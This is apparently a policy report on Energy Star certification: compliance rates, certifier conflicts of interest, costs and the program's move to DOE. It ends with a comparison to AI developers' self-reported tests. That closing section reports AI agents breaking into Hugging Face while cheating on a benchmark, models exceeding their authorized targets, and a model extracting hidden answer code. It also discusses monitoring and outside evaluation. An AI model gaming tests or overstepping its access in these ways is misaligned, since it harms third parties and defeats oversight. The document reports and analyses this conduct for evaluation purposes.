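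The heating institute cited the 2012 figure because its own products had done better. Across eight product groups in its certification program, 97.2 percent complied. Its president, Stephen Yurek, said in SNIPS NEWS's *AHRI program exceeds EPA compliance rate* (2013) that EPA had disqualified the other 2.8 percent using information the institute had supplied. This is to the institute's credit, since a trade body could be tempted to protect its members. But Energy Star's average was a poor benchmark for heating equipment, because light bulbs and light fixtures lowered it. They accounted for 277 of the 323 products that lost the label in 2012, according to a table in the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's article *ENERGY STAR Disqualifications on the Rise*.

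The same problem affects comparisons between years. Separating lighting and fans from everything else gives a clearer picture:

| Product group | 2014: tested | 2014: disqualified | 2023: tested | 2023: disqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting and fans | 422 | 39 (9%) | 213 | 50 (23%) |
| Everything else | 1,648 | 19 (1%) | 1,005 | 24 (2%) |

In both years, about 98 or 99 percent of the other products kept the label. The 23 percent for lighting and fans is not a true failure rate. EPA disqualified 18 LED bulbs in 2023, and certifiers completed tests on only 21 that year. Some of the 18 had probably failed in earlier years, since EPA warns that the 2023 disqualifications may include such cases. The 94 percent figure is therefore the number of models in one set divided by the number in a partly different set.

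Raw counts of disqualifications are an even less reliable guide. Beveridge & Diamond counted 169 disqualified products outside lighting in 2015, up from 51 in 2014, and suggested that EPA was enforcing the rules more aggressively. But 75 of the 169 were windows, doors and skylights, compared with one the year before. The count included every model number that lost the label, so a few failures in large product families could have caused much of the increase.

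### The record on light bulbs

Certifiers check light bulbs for brightness, colour, starting time and lifespan as well as energy use, so a bulb that uses no more electricity than it should can still fail. Jantz-Sell (2014), in *Overview of CFL Verification Testing Results Jan 2010-Apr 2014*, reported that many of the 424 compact fluorescent models tested had failed at least one test. Some of the failures were marginal. For example, in a test that switched bulbs on and off rapidly, at least five out of six samples had to survive, and a model with two failures could be tested again.

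The lifespan test for LED bulbs takes 6,000 hours, or about nine months, but a manufacturer can get a provisional certificate after 3,000. Between 2012 and 2020, 36 provisionally certified products did not successfully complete the test. EPA took them off the list but did not count them as disqualified, so the disqualification rates for LED bulbs exclude them.

Bulbs are also unusual in that several companies often sell one manufacturer's bulb under their own brands, so a single bad design can appear in shops under many names. In 2014, EPA disqualified 11 compact fluorescent bulb designs, which removed the label from 33 products. The brand owners had not made the bulbs and may have known little about their quality.

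In 2013, EPA began tracking each of these suppliers' failure rate. If at least five of a supplier's bulbs had been tested and its failure rate was above average, EPA considered more of its models for testing. Companies that sold a failing bulb had to show how they would control the quality of everything else they bought from the same supplier. This gave them a reason to press the supplier to improve or to switch to another one.

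The disqualification rate for compact fluorescent bulbs fell by a third between 2013 and 2016, and four of the five worst suppliers did not certify any of these bulbs under the next specification. EPA credited its extra oversight. The evidence partly supports this, because the rate fell even though EPA was deliberately testing more bulbs from poor suppliers, which would normally raise it. However, EPA had no comparison group. The new specification alone may have driven out weak suppliers, or they may have been leaving a shrinking market as shoppers turned to LEDs.

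EPA then applied the same approach to LED bulbs, and started comparing their suppliers in 2017:

| Year | LED bulbs disqualified, out of those tested | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 14 of 92 | 15% |
| 2016 | 26 of 153 | 17% |
| 2017 | 35 of 195 | 18% |
| 2018 | 38 of 284 | 13% |
| 2019 | 37 of 293 | 13% |
| 2020 | 54 of 481 | 11% |

The rate fell after 2017, but a small number of suppliers continued to cause a large share of the failures. Among the 53 suppliers with at least five bulbs tested by the end of 2020, 14 had no disqualifications, while the worst had six out of nine. Another supplier had 37 disqualifications out of 100 bulbs tested. In 2020 alone, 12 of its 26 tested bulbs failed, more than a fifth of that year's LED disqualifications. Its rate may be somewhat inflated, since EPA tends to nominate models for testing from suppliers with bad records. Even so, after several years of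 extra attention, its bulbs were still failing and it was still in the program.

In 2021, EPA cut the share of LED bulbs that certifiers had to test from 10 to 5 percent because quality had improved and the tests were expensive compared with the value of the bulbs. In November 2022, it proposed ending the label for lighting by the end of 2024 because efficient LEDs had become the norm, according to *EPA to Remove ENERGY STAR Rating for Lighting*, a blog post by the supplier Brand Lighting. The January 2026 list of categories for verification testing no longer includes bulbs or general light fixtures, though downlights and decorative light strings remain.

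Removing the category with the most failures will probably raise the overall compliance rate even if no product improves. Without the 132 lighting products tested and the 45 lighting products disqualified in 2023, that year's compliance rate would have been 97 percent instead of 94 percent.

### Did the label become more reliable?

The 94 percent compliance rate for 2023 can't be fairly compared with the 98 percent that the EPA Office of Inspector General found for electronics in 2009, or with the 82 percent of appliances that passed DOE's spot check in 2010, because all three used different products and pass rules. The inspector general's figure is the share of individual units that passed, with two units for each of 60 electronics models and no margin for error. DOE counted models of household appliances and allowed a 5 percent margin. The 2023 figure covers dozens of categories, some with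 a margin and some without, and counts only the failures that EPA upheld.

Nominations also distort the comparison. Suppose certifiers test 100 models, half nominated by EPA and half drawn at random, and 12 percent of the nominated models fail but only 4 percent of the random ones do. The overall compliance rate is 92 percent, although about 96 percent of ordinary models would pass. If EPA got better at identifying models likely to fail, and 20 percent of its nominations failed, the rate would drop to 88 percent with no change in the products on sale.

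DOE picked its 2010 models at random, so nominations did not affect its results. The 94 percent for 2023 probably understates how reliable a typical labelled product is, because it includes models nominated on suspicion. The size of the effect is unknown, because EPA also nominates models for other reasons, such as their popularity in rebate programs, and its 2023 summary gives one rate for nominated and random models combined.

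A fairer comparison looks at similar products before and after 2011:

| Product group | Under self-certification | 2014 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics and office equipment | 1 of 60 models failed, in both units tested (2%) | 8 of 510 disqualified (2%) | 6 of 279 disqualified (2%) |
| Product types in DOE's pilot | 19 to 24 of 239 referred to EPA (8–10%) | None disqualified; number tested not given separately | 1 to 6 of 189 disqualified (1–3%) |

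The pilot covered refrigerators, freezers, clothes washers, dishwashers, room air conditioners and water heaters. The 2023 range is wide because EPA disqualified five "refrigerators and freezers" without saying whether they were household, commercial or laboratory models.

The failure rate for electronics barely changed. Most electronics had met the specification comfortably in 2009, so outside certifiers probably had few false claims to stop. The categories are not identical and the 2009 sample was small, but these figures give no evidence that certification made electronics more likely to meet the specification.

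Household appliances seem to have improved. Their failure rate fell from about one in ten to no more than about one in 30, even though certifiers were now testing nominated models as well as random ones. Part of the fall may be due to how EPA counts failures, because DOE's referrals were not final decisions and EPA might have dismissed some. Also, some of the 2010 failures were air conditioners that manufacturers were already discontinuing.

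If the improvement is real, certification before sale is only one possible cause. The threat of yearly testing began at the same time, and DOE had started to enforce the federal minimum standards more actively. Any of these could have made manufacturers more careful.

Data from the first year of the new system could have helped separate these causes. By the end of 2011, certification bodies had certified over 15,000 products and registered another 10,000 for verification testing only. Most of these 10,000 were presumably older models that manufacturers had certified themselves. Both groups were on sale at the same time and faced the same tests, so a higher failure rate among the older models would have been good evidence that third-party certification before sale made a difference. But EPA reported only the total for the year, 53 disqualifications. None of the assessments described above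 compares the two groups or otherwise measures the effect of the 2011 change.

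## What weaknesses remain in third-party certification?

Third-party certification should keep fake products like the ones GAO made up off the Energy Star list, but it still has weaknesses. Manufacturers complain about its cost, and they choose and pay the certifiers that judge their products. Certifiers must apply EPA's test methods and specifications even when these are poor or out of date. The system also needs a government agency to run it, and in 2025 the Trump administration planned to eliminate the program.

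### What certification costs

In its 2011 review, GAO asked 23 manufacturers to compare third-party certification with self-certification. Twenty-one said third-party certification made the label more expensive to obtain, and 11 of them said much more expensive. Many manufacturers, and both of the trade associations GAO interviewed, considered outside testing and certification an unnecessary expense. GAO did not report costs in dollars, so its survey doesn't show how large the added expense was.

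Manufacturers pay for both certification before sale and the yearly verification tests. Testing a model costs about the same whether it sells well or badly, so the expense matters most for products with low sales. When EPA ran its own tests of computers and monitors, it paid up to $1,500 a model. That is 1.5 cents per unit over 100,000 sales, but $5 per unit over 300 sales. The manufacturer must also pay the certifier's fee.

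Small companies made this point to GAO. One manufacturer said that certifying specialty or one-of-a-kind products would cost too much and would force their makers out of the program. Others predicted that large companies would dominate the market and that prices would rise. Eight of the 23 manufacturers had considered labelling fewer products because of the program's changes, and two had considered leaving. Nine planned no change and four planned to label more. The changes also included a new "Most Efficient" designation for the best labelled models, which some manufacturers disliked, so these answers were not only about certification.

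If a company leaves an efficient model uncertified to save money, shoppers may pass it over. Many efficient products already lacked the label before 2011. Certification costs could increase the number of unlabelled efficient products, but the compliance rate would not reflect this because certifiers retest only labelled products.

Retailers, utilities and state agencies were more positive. Many told GAO that outside certification made the program more credible, and officials at one state agency expected a "huge positive impact" on consumer confidence. These groups benefit from reliable figures without paying the certifiers, so their approval doesn't prove that the benefits exceed the costs. Still, certifiers approve some 13,000 products a year despite the expense.

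The agencies could have avoided some of the cost of retesting. A later GAO review found that some models had gone through verification testing twice while others went untested. GAO recommended that EPA tell DOE which models its certifiers had selected for testing. EPA objected that this could take a lot of work, and GAO reworded the recommendation to give EPA more flexibility.

### Should a clean record earn an exemption?

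Electronics manufacturers took their complaint to Congress. The *ENERGY STAR Regulatory Improvement Act* (2014), a House bill by Representative Steve Womack, would have given EPA 180 days to revise the certification requirements for makers of consumer, home and office electronics. Companies would have benefited after complying with all of the program's requirements for at least 18 months.

Lawmakers have repeatedly proposed ending or relaxing mandatory third-party certification. According to In Compliance Magazine, section 1104 of the Senate's Energy Policy Modernization Act of 2015 would have eliminated the requirement. A House Energy and Commerce Committee (2017) discussion draft again set the threshold for exemption at 18 months, but allowed the government to ask exempt companies for test data. The Consumer Technology Association (2020), which represents electronics companies, supported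 similar language in another House bill, H.R. 3962, saying that relief would let its members participate more fully in the program.

None of these proposals has ended the requirement. In November 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described third-party certification as mandatory for Energy Star products.

Johnson, who testified for the electronics industry at the 2017 hearing, argued that manufacturers should be able to "earn their way out" of certification. Any that later broke the rules would have to return to certification, and verification testing would continue for all manufacturers. Regulators could then concentrate on companies that had given them a reason to worry.

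The record on electronics gives this argument some support, because the failure rate was about the same before and after 2011. If outside certification prevents few failures in these categories, manufacturers are paying for a check that adds little.

NRDC opposed the exemption because it would "essentially gut" pre-sale certification of electronics. Verification testing would continue, but at the 5 percent minimum for computers and televisions, most false claims would go untested for years.

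Eighteen months of compliance is also weak evidence that a company's claims are accurate, because certifiers test so few of its products. If a manufacturer has ten models on the list, each with a 5 percent chance of selection a year, the chance that certifiers test none of them in 18 months is about 46 percent (0.95 to the 15th power). The company would then have a clean record even if all ten claims were false.

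A convincing record would take far more tests. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 20 of a company's models fail, a certifier would need to test about 59 randomly chosen models without a failure. If 5 percent of models were tested each year, a company would need almost 800 listed models to reach that number in 18 months. And because outsiders would have been checking the company's claims throughout, the record wouldn't show how it would behave without them.

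The evidence therefore supports exempting particular products from third-party certification more strongly than exempting particular companies. When nearly every model comfortably beats the specification, as the monitors did in 2009, manufacturers have little to gain from a false claim. The exemption would have to end when a new specification made the label hard to earn again.

### Manufacturers choose and pay the certifier

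Companies pay the certifiers that judge their products. If a certifier is strict, a client can often take its next model to another of the about 20 recognized certification bodies. Even a certifier that isn't corrupt may therefore accept a doubtful claim about a product family or fail to ask where a test report came from.

EPA's written conditions for certifiers limit the conflict. The table summarizes the main rules and the gaps they leave.

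| Risk | Rule | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| A lenient certifier attracts more clients | EPA may audit certifiers and examine their test data; a certifier that loses its recognition can no longer certify products | Audits are at EPA's discretion, with no minimum number |
| A certifier avoids testing suspect models | EPA can choose some of the models; the certifier draws the rest at random | The certifier carries out the random draw |
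| A manufacturer supplies an unusually good unit for retesting | The certifier must obtain the unit, preferably from a shop | Some expensive or made-to-order products come from the factory |
| A certifier hides a client's failure | It must tell EPA before it tells the manufacturer | EPA depends on the certifier to report the result |
| A manufacturer's laboratory produces favourable results | The certifier inspects the laboratory and takes responsibility for its data | The manufacturer pays the certifier that inspects it |
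| A certifier favours its largest clients | It must accept applicants of any size and treat all laboratories' reports alike | EPA's conditions do not require certifiers to publish their fees |

The threat of losing recognition is probably the strongest of these protections, because a certifier that bends the rules for one client risks its income from all its Energy Star clients. EPA also requires a certifier that loses its accreditation or recognition to tell every company whose products it has certified, so the news would quickly spread through the industry.

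Certifiers must also have a procedure for *challenge testing*, in which someone disputes a labelled product's performance. The certifier decides whether the challenge has merit, and is not allowed to make the challenger share the details with the challenged company. Before 2011, officials relied on competitors to report false claims but gave them little help. Now a company that suspects a rival's claim is false can go to a certifier, which must consider the complaint.

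The most serious weakness is that each certification body retests the models it certified. A failed retest may embarrass the certifier as well as the manufacturer, especially if the original test report contained signs of trouble. An independent laboratory usually runs the retest, which makes a bad result harder to conceal, but the certifier selects the laboratory, obtains the product and reports the outcome.

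The low failure rates since 2011 can't show how much this weakness matters, because most of the data come from the certifiers' own tests. EPA could learn more by comparing failure rates between certifiers and having a different body retest a sample of each certifier's products. DOE's tests are only a partial substitute, because they target suspect models and leave out several types of appliance.

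Letting manufacturers use their own laboratories adds to the risk of biased results but saves money, since a large company may already have the best equipment for testing its products. EPA's conditions require *proficiency testing* only when EPA or DOE considers it necessary. This testing checks whether a manufacturer's laboratory gets the same results as an independent one. Regular comparisons would be a cheap way to detect a laboratory whose results always favour its owner.

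### What a certifier cannot correct

An honest certifier will confirm a misleading figure if the official test leaves out part of a product's energy use, as could have happened with LG's ice makers. GAO also found in 2007 that some products qualified based on their standby consumption rather than the energy they used when fully operating.

A specification can also become too easy to meet. In 2010, EPA estimated that more than 87 percent of standard dishwashers would meet a stricter level that DOE had scheduled for July 2011. Even if certifiers had checked all of those dishwashers correctly, shoppers would have learned almost nothing from the label. EPA replaced the specification with one that it expected only 21 percent of models to meet. For gas furnaces, it chose a level that only 8 to 13 percent of existing models could reach, well below its usual target of 25 percent, because it expected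 more qualifying models to become available.

Under their 2009 agreement, EPA and DOE were to review specifications for long-lived products, such as appliances, at least every three years or when labelled products reached about 35 percent of the market. For fast-changing products, such as office equipment, the interval was about two years. Energy Star's *Product Specifications & Partner Commitments Search* gives the date when each current specification took effect. In April 2026, some were much older than that schedule would suggest:

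| Product | Current specification in effect since |
|---|---|
| Commercial steam cookers | August 2003 |
| Commercial griddles | May 2009 |
| Geothermal heat pumps | January 2012 |
| Furnaces | February 2013 |
| Household refrigerators and freezers | September 2014 |
| Clothes dryers | May 2017 |
| Clothes washers | February 2018 |
| Computers | October 2025 |

The agencies had promised to review specifications, not to change them every time, so an old specification does not prove neglect. A review may leave a specification unchanged because few models qualify or no better technology is available. But a refrigerator specification more than 11 years old at least needs an explanation, since manufacturers have had that long to improve their products.

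EPA's Most Efficient designation is a partial remedy because it can single out the best products while the ordinary specification ages, but it had limits from the start. GAO found in 2011 that none of the almost 600 labelled refrigerators with ice dispensers in the door met the designation's criteria. About half of the manufacturers GAO interviewed thought the designation might harm the program, partly because it would make the ordinary label second-class.

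### Who can overrule EPA?

EPA sets the specification, judges disputed test results and decides whether a product loses the label. In a 2011 review, GAO found no independent administrative process for challenging these decisions. An EPA official told GAO that disqualifications were final, with no judicial or formal administrative review.

EPA maintained that the program is voluntary and relies on trademark law and its agreements with partners, but some companies had little practical choice. Nine of the 23 manufacturers in GAO's survey said that retailers' demand for the label was very or extremely important in their decision to use it, although eight said it did not matter at all. One manufacturer sold almost entirely to government buyers that had to purchase Energy Star products. A mistaken disqualification could hurt such a company as much as a regulator's ban.

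Manufacturers also complained that EPA did not explain its decisions. One maker of LED lighting told GAO that EPA had asked it for more testing than it asked of companies using a different technology. EPA reduced the requirement after discussions, but the manufacturer said the agency never clearly justified the requirement, and the company had nobody else to ask. Other companies valued the informal approach, which let the program respond quickly to change.

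GAO recommended that EPA assess whether it needed an independent review process for specifications and disqualifications. EPA neither agreed nor disagreed at the time. In April 2015, it completed a study of how it had handled almost 300 failed verification tests since 2012. According to GAO, EPA had standardized its handling of failures and added several layers of internal review for disputed products. EPA concluded that it no longer needed independent review, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented.

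GAO had asked EPA only to assess whether changes were needed, and EPA did so, but it was judging its own procedures. GAO described the assessment as covering disqualifications, not the setting of specifications. A company that thinks EPA has misread a test result now has more chances to object, but it still has to persuade EPA.

An appeals process would protect manufacturers better than shoppers. Manufacturers have a reason to challenge a disqualification or an overly strict specification, but they are unlikely to appeal when their own products qualify too easily. Criticism of lenient specifications has come from groups like Consumers Union and from inspectors general, so a fair review process would need to include them too.

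### The threat to end the program

EPA's control of specifications became a more serious weakness in 2025, when the administration planned to eliminate Energy Star. Congress had directed EPA and DOE to run the program, according to Fortune. Sarah Gleeson of Project Drawdown, a climate nonprofit, warned that without the label consumers would find it harder to get trustworthy information about energy use. The administration requested no money for the EPA office that included the program in fiscal year 2026, according to Utility Dive.

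Despite the threat to the program, Congress's 2026 funding law required EPA to spend at least $33,024,000 on Energy Star, close to the $32.1 million the agency received for it in 2024. But the program had already been shrinking for years. Its budget authority was $53.3 million in 2011, and EPA's funding for it was $44.2 million in 2015, not adjusted for inflation.

Some of the work stopped despite the money. According to the agencies' transition plan, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, EPA has not "engaged in updating specifications since early 2025". Some new specifications took effect after that, including those for computers and dehumidifiers in October 2025, and Energy Star (2025) listed a finished furnace specification due to take effect on July 31, 2026. EPA had presumably done most of the work on these before the halt. In August 2025, Energy Star suspended its specification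 for audio and video products, so the kind of equipment that had passed easily in 2009 could no longer earn the label.

In an April 2026 letter to Congress published by ASHRAE (2026), a professional society for heating and cooling engineers, a coalition said that Energy Star had also lost a significant amount of staff, institutional knowledge and contracted capacity. The coalition was asking for $36 million, so it had reason to stress the damage. Contracting Business' *Department of Energy Takes Control of Energy Star Efficiency Program* reported that staff reductions had slowed the certification of new products.

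Private certifiers could still review test reports during this period, but they could not write a new specification or take over EPA's decisions on disqualification. If a specification is not updated, more models meet it each year, and the label gradually becomes less useful even though the compliance rate may stay high or rise.

### The move to the Department of Energy

On March 3, 2026, EPA and DOE agreed that DOE would take over. Their *2026 Memorandum of Agreement on the ENERGY STAR Program* (2026) is three pages long and not binding. It is meant to last ten years, but either agency can leave with 365 days' notice, and all the work depends on available funds and staff. The agencies gave themselves 90 days to agree on a transition plan and took almost twice that long, finishing on August 28.

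The plan sets July 2027 as the target for completing the transfer. Utility Dive reported that the plan commits DOE to recruit staff for essential functions, and that EPA will send DOE its unspent 2026 funds through an interagency agreement. Funding for 2027 was less certain. According to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers article *Congress Considers Future of ENERGY STAR as DOE Transition Begins*, the House Appropriations Committee proposed about $33 million but still routed it through EPA. The Senate had not yet published its bill.

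Moving Energy Star from EPA to DOE requires considerable legal work. Alliance to Save Energy's *ENERGY STAR at the Crossroads* noted that the contracts for running the program are between private parties and EPA, not DOE. Certifiers also promised EPA in writing to do things such as report failures. Unless the agencies replace or transfer those promises, it could become unclear which agency a certifier must obey. *ENERGY STAR Transition Plan Sets Twelve-Month Path from EPA to DOE* (2026), by ASA, a trade association for plumbing and heating suppliers, adds that DOE must also take over agreements with Canada, Japan and Switzerland.

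There are good reasons to put DOE in charge. It already develops the test procedures and runs the federal minimum standards. The Association of Home Appliance Manufacturers called DOE a "natural fit" for appliances, according to Utility Dive. A single agency could resolve a dispute like the one over LG's ice makers without referring the result to another. The 2017 discussion draft would also have made DOE the lead agency.

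DOE's record is a reason for caution, since its officials resisted independent testing in 2009 and had failed to carry out their own plan for stronger checks. Its current policy is also hard to reconcile with its new role. In June 2026, DOE announced a proposed rule to end federal requirements for home appliances and equipment that it says raise costs and restrict choice (*Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates*, 2026). If DOE removes a minimum standard, the Energy Star specification may be the only efficiency threshold left for that product.

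The new agreement also replaces the 2009 one without repeating its commitments to testing in accredited laboratories and regular reviews of specifications. The program's own rules and its agreements with manufacturers still require third-party certification. But EPA introduced the requirement through those documents, so without new legislation DOE could probably weaken it or grant electronics makers the exemption proposed in bills that Congress never passed.

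### Would a private label be safer?

Bloomberg Law's *EPA’s Popular Energy Star Program Moved to Energy Department* (2026) reports that EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, had spoken of privatizing Energy Star as an alternative to moving it to DOE. The events of 2025 provide one argument for privatizing it, since a private owner would not lose its budget because an administration changed its mind. Private organizations also already do most of the testing and certification.

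Private organizations can write specifications too. The Consortium for Energy Efficiency, a nonprofit whose members include utilities and state energy offices, develops them for its members' programs. Home Depot had a label called Eco Options, which covered energy efficiency among other concerns. In electrical safety, manufacturers have long relied on private testing and certification.

Careless certification is harder to detect for energy use than for electrical safety. A dangerous appliance may cause a fire or a shock, which can expose a careless certifier, but few owners will notice that a refrigerator uses 20 percent more electricity than its maker claimed. A private energy label could therefore keep an undeserved good reputation for years.

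A private owner of the label would also need income. If manufacturers provided it, the owner would have the same conflict of interest as the certifiers when it wrote the specification and removed failing products, and no agency above it would audit the certifiers or choose products for testing. If several labels competed, a manufacturer could pick the easiest one to earn. Utilities could fund a label instead, since their rebates depend on accurate figures, but they would have to agree on common rules and teach shoppers to recognize a new mark.

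Manufacturers saw value in government ownership. Some of the program partners GAO interviewed in 2011 thought another label could replace Energy Star but would lack credibility without federal support. McGuire (2017), who led the appliance manufacturers' association, told Congress that the program needed reform but belonged in the federal government. His preference is more persuasive because his members would have been among the most likely to gain influence over a private label.

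## What does the case say about AI developers that report their own test results?

Companies that build the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, test their own models and publish the results, much as refrigerator makers did before 2011. They usually release a new model with its scores on *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of problems, and a *system card*, which describes their safety tests. They also set *safety thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger precautions, and judge for themselves whether a model has reached one.

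Outsiders do some of the testing of AI models. OpenAI has supported independent tests of unreleased models since GPT-4. For GPT-5 it arranged outside assessments of deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, among other subjects. But the developer decides whom to invite, and the outside tests supplement its own. The table shows how much outsiders contributed to five results from 2026.

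| Result | Who produced it | Outside contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark | Ran the whole test |
| Length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete | METR, a nonprofit evaluator | Ran the whole test, with access that OpenAI granted |
| Argument about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report | Anthropic | METR reviewed the argument |
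| Share of Anthropic's AI research that its model Claude leads | Anthropic, using its own models as raters | None when published |
| How often GPT-6 Astra goes beyond its authorized target | OpenAI | None in the published figure |

### Claims that look plausible on paper

Like the figures on GAO's false applications, some of the figures that AI developers publish look plausible, but nobody outside the company has checked them.

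In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the company rated its work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organization. The scale runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works without a human. At level 4, AI "leads," meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

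Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind its 26 percent figure. The company acknowledged that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Outsiders would struggle to spot a mistake because they cannot see the tasks, and 16 or 36 percent would have looked just as plausible. It isn't obvious whether Anthropic would prefer a high or low figure, since a high one advertises its product but also invites regulation. Anthropic also has no threshold to clear, so it has less to gain from a small exaggeration than a manufacturer whose product falls just short of the Energy Star specification.

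An outside organization, METR, did review an earlier claim by Anthropic on the same subject. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research because the survey's sample was too small and its questions were too coarse. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR further objected that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

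METR could find these faults by reading, without running a test. The weakness of such a review is that its evidence comes from the company under review. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in 2025, Anthropic gave it unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. To deceive METR, a company would have had to make all of these agree, which is much harder than answering one e-mail, as the sham maker of GAO's room air cleaner did.

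Anthropic's monitoring figures are ambiguous. Raj reports that about 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Monitoring software blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that Anthropic analysed, or more than 21,000 in all. A low rate could mean that the agents rarely did anything wrong, or that the monitor missed most of what they did wrong. Energy Star's disqualification counts were ambiguous in the same way. To find out how much the monitor misses, someone would have to plant harmful actions and count how many it stopped. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators track its main metrics.

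In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that Astra did so in 0 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested without the safeguards on its public version.

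The improvement may well be real, but zero failures in 100 trials would still be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 3 percent, which matters for a system that people use thousands of times a day. An outside tester would also want to know how closely Astra's training resembled the test, and to try different scenarios.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. To take the test, a model needs a *harness*, software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember from one move to the next.

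ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own tools, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering.

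| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made more difference than the reasoning effort. Astra did better with OpenAI's tools and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7 percent run.

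This resembles the dispute over LG's refrigerators, where the result depended on whether the tester left the ice maker on. OpenAI has a better case than LG had. In July, before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. If customers normally use these settings, then DOE's principle that a test should reproduce ordinary use supports the higher score. But the Standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, so it is the better basis for comparing them.

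Many reports compared Astra's score of 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, even though the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made this mistake. On the Standard harness, which Sol had used, Astra scored 62.7 percent, still eight times Sol's score.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores, each with its test conditions. DOE could not have done that for LG, because a product either carries the Energy Star label or does not. For AI, the example supports publishing the test conditions with the score and having someone other than the developer set those conditions.

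### Retesting and the problem of cheating

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. It uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such cases.

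| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considered none of them robust. It still concluded that the model would not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, so the independent retest still relied partly on the developer's figures.

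Energy Star's verification tests can also give an uncertain result, but a formula set before anyone sees the data determines the outcome. METR had a rule too, but it worked well only while cheating was rare. With so much cheating, leaving out the attempts that involved it removed several of the longest and most informative tasks.

Rival companies can also test each other's products, as officials hoped manufacturers would under self-certification. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2025. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic noted that designing such tests involves more choices than any single team could explore. Rivals can test AI models more easily than refrigerators because anyone can use a released model over the internet. But outsiders cannot do this with a model that a company is still training.

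### Who pays, and who opens the door

Some AI evaluators have avoided the conflict of interest that Energy Star's manufacturer-paid certifiers face. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, accepts no fee for reviewing OpenAI's safety tests, although OpenAI pays for the computing and lends it equipment and office space, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months.

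Accenture, a consulting firm, is closer to the Energy Star pattern. Anthropic is paying Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

Access is a bigger obstacle to outside testing of AI than money. An Energy Star certifier can buy a refrigerator in a shop, but an evaluator cannot buy an unreleased model or its training records. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks come from unreleased models, because a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) could do harm inside the company long before its release. Apollo, itself an evaluator, says that tests of the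 finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in.

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside researchers who work inside the company with the same kind of access as employees. The first agreements differed widely.

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, but not to customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public, but cannot veto findings |
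| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which employees they may speak to | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models, tests and records | OpenAI can ask for redactions and bars results about models it uses only internally |

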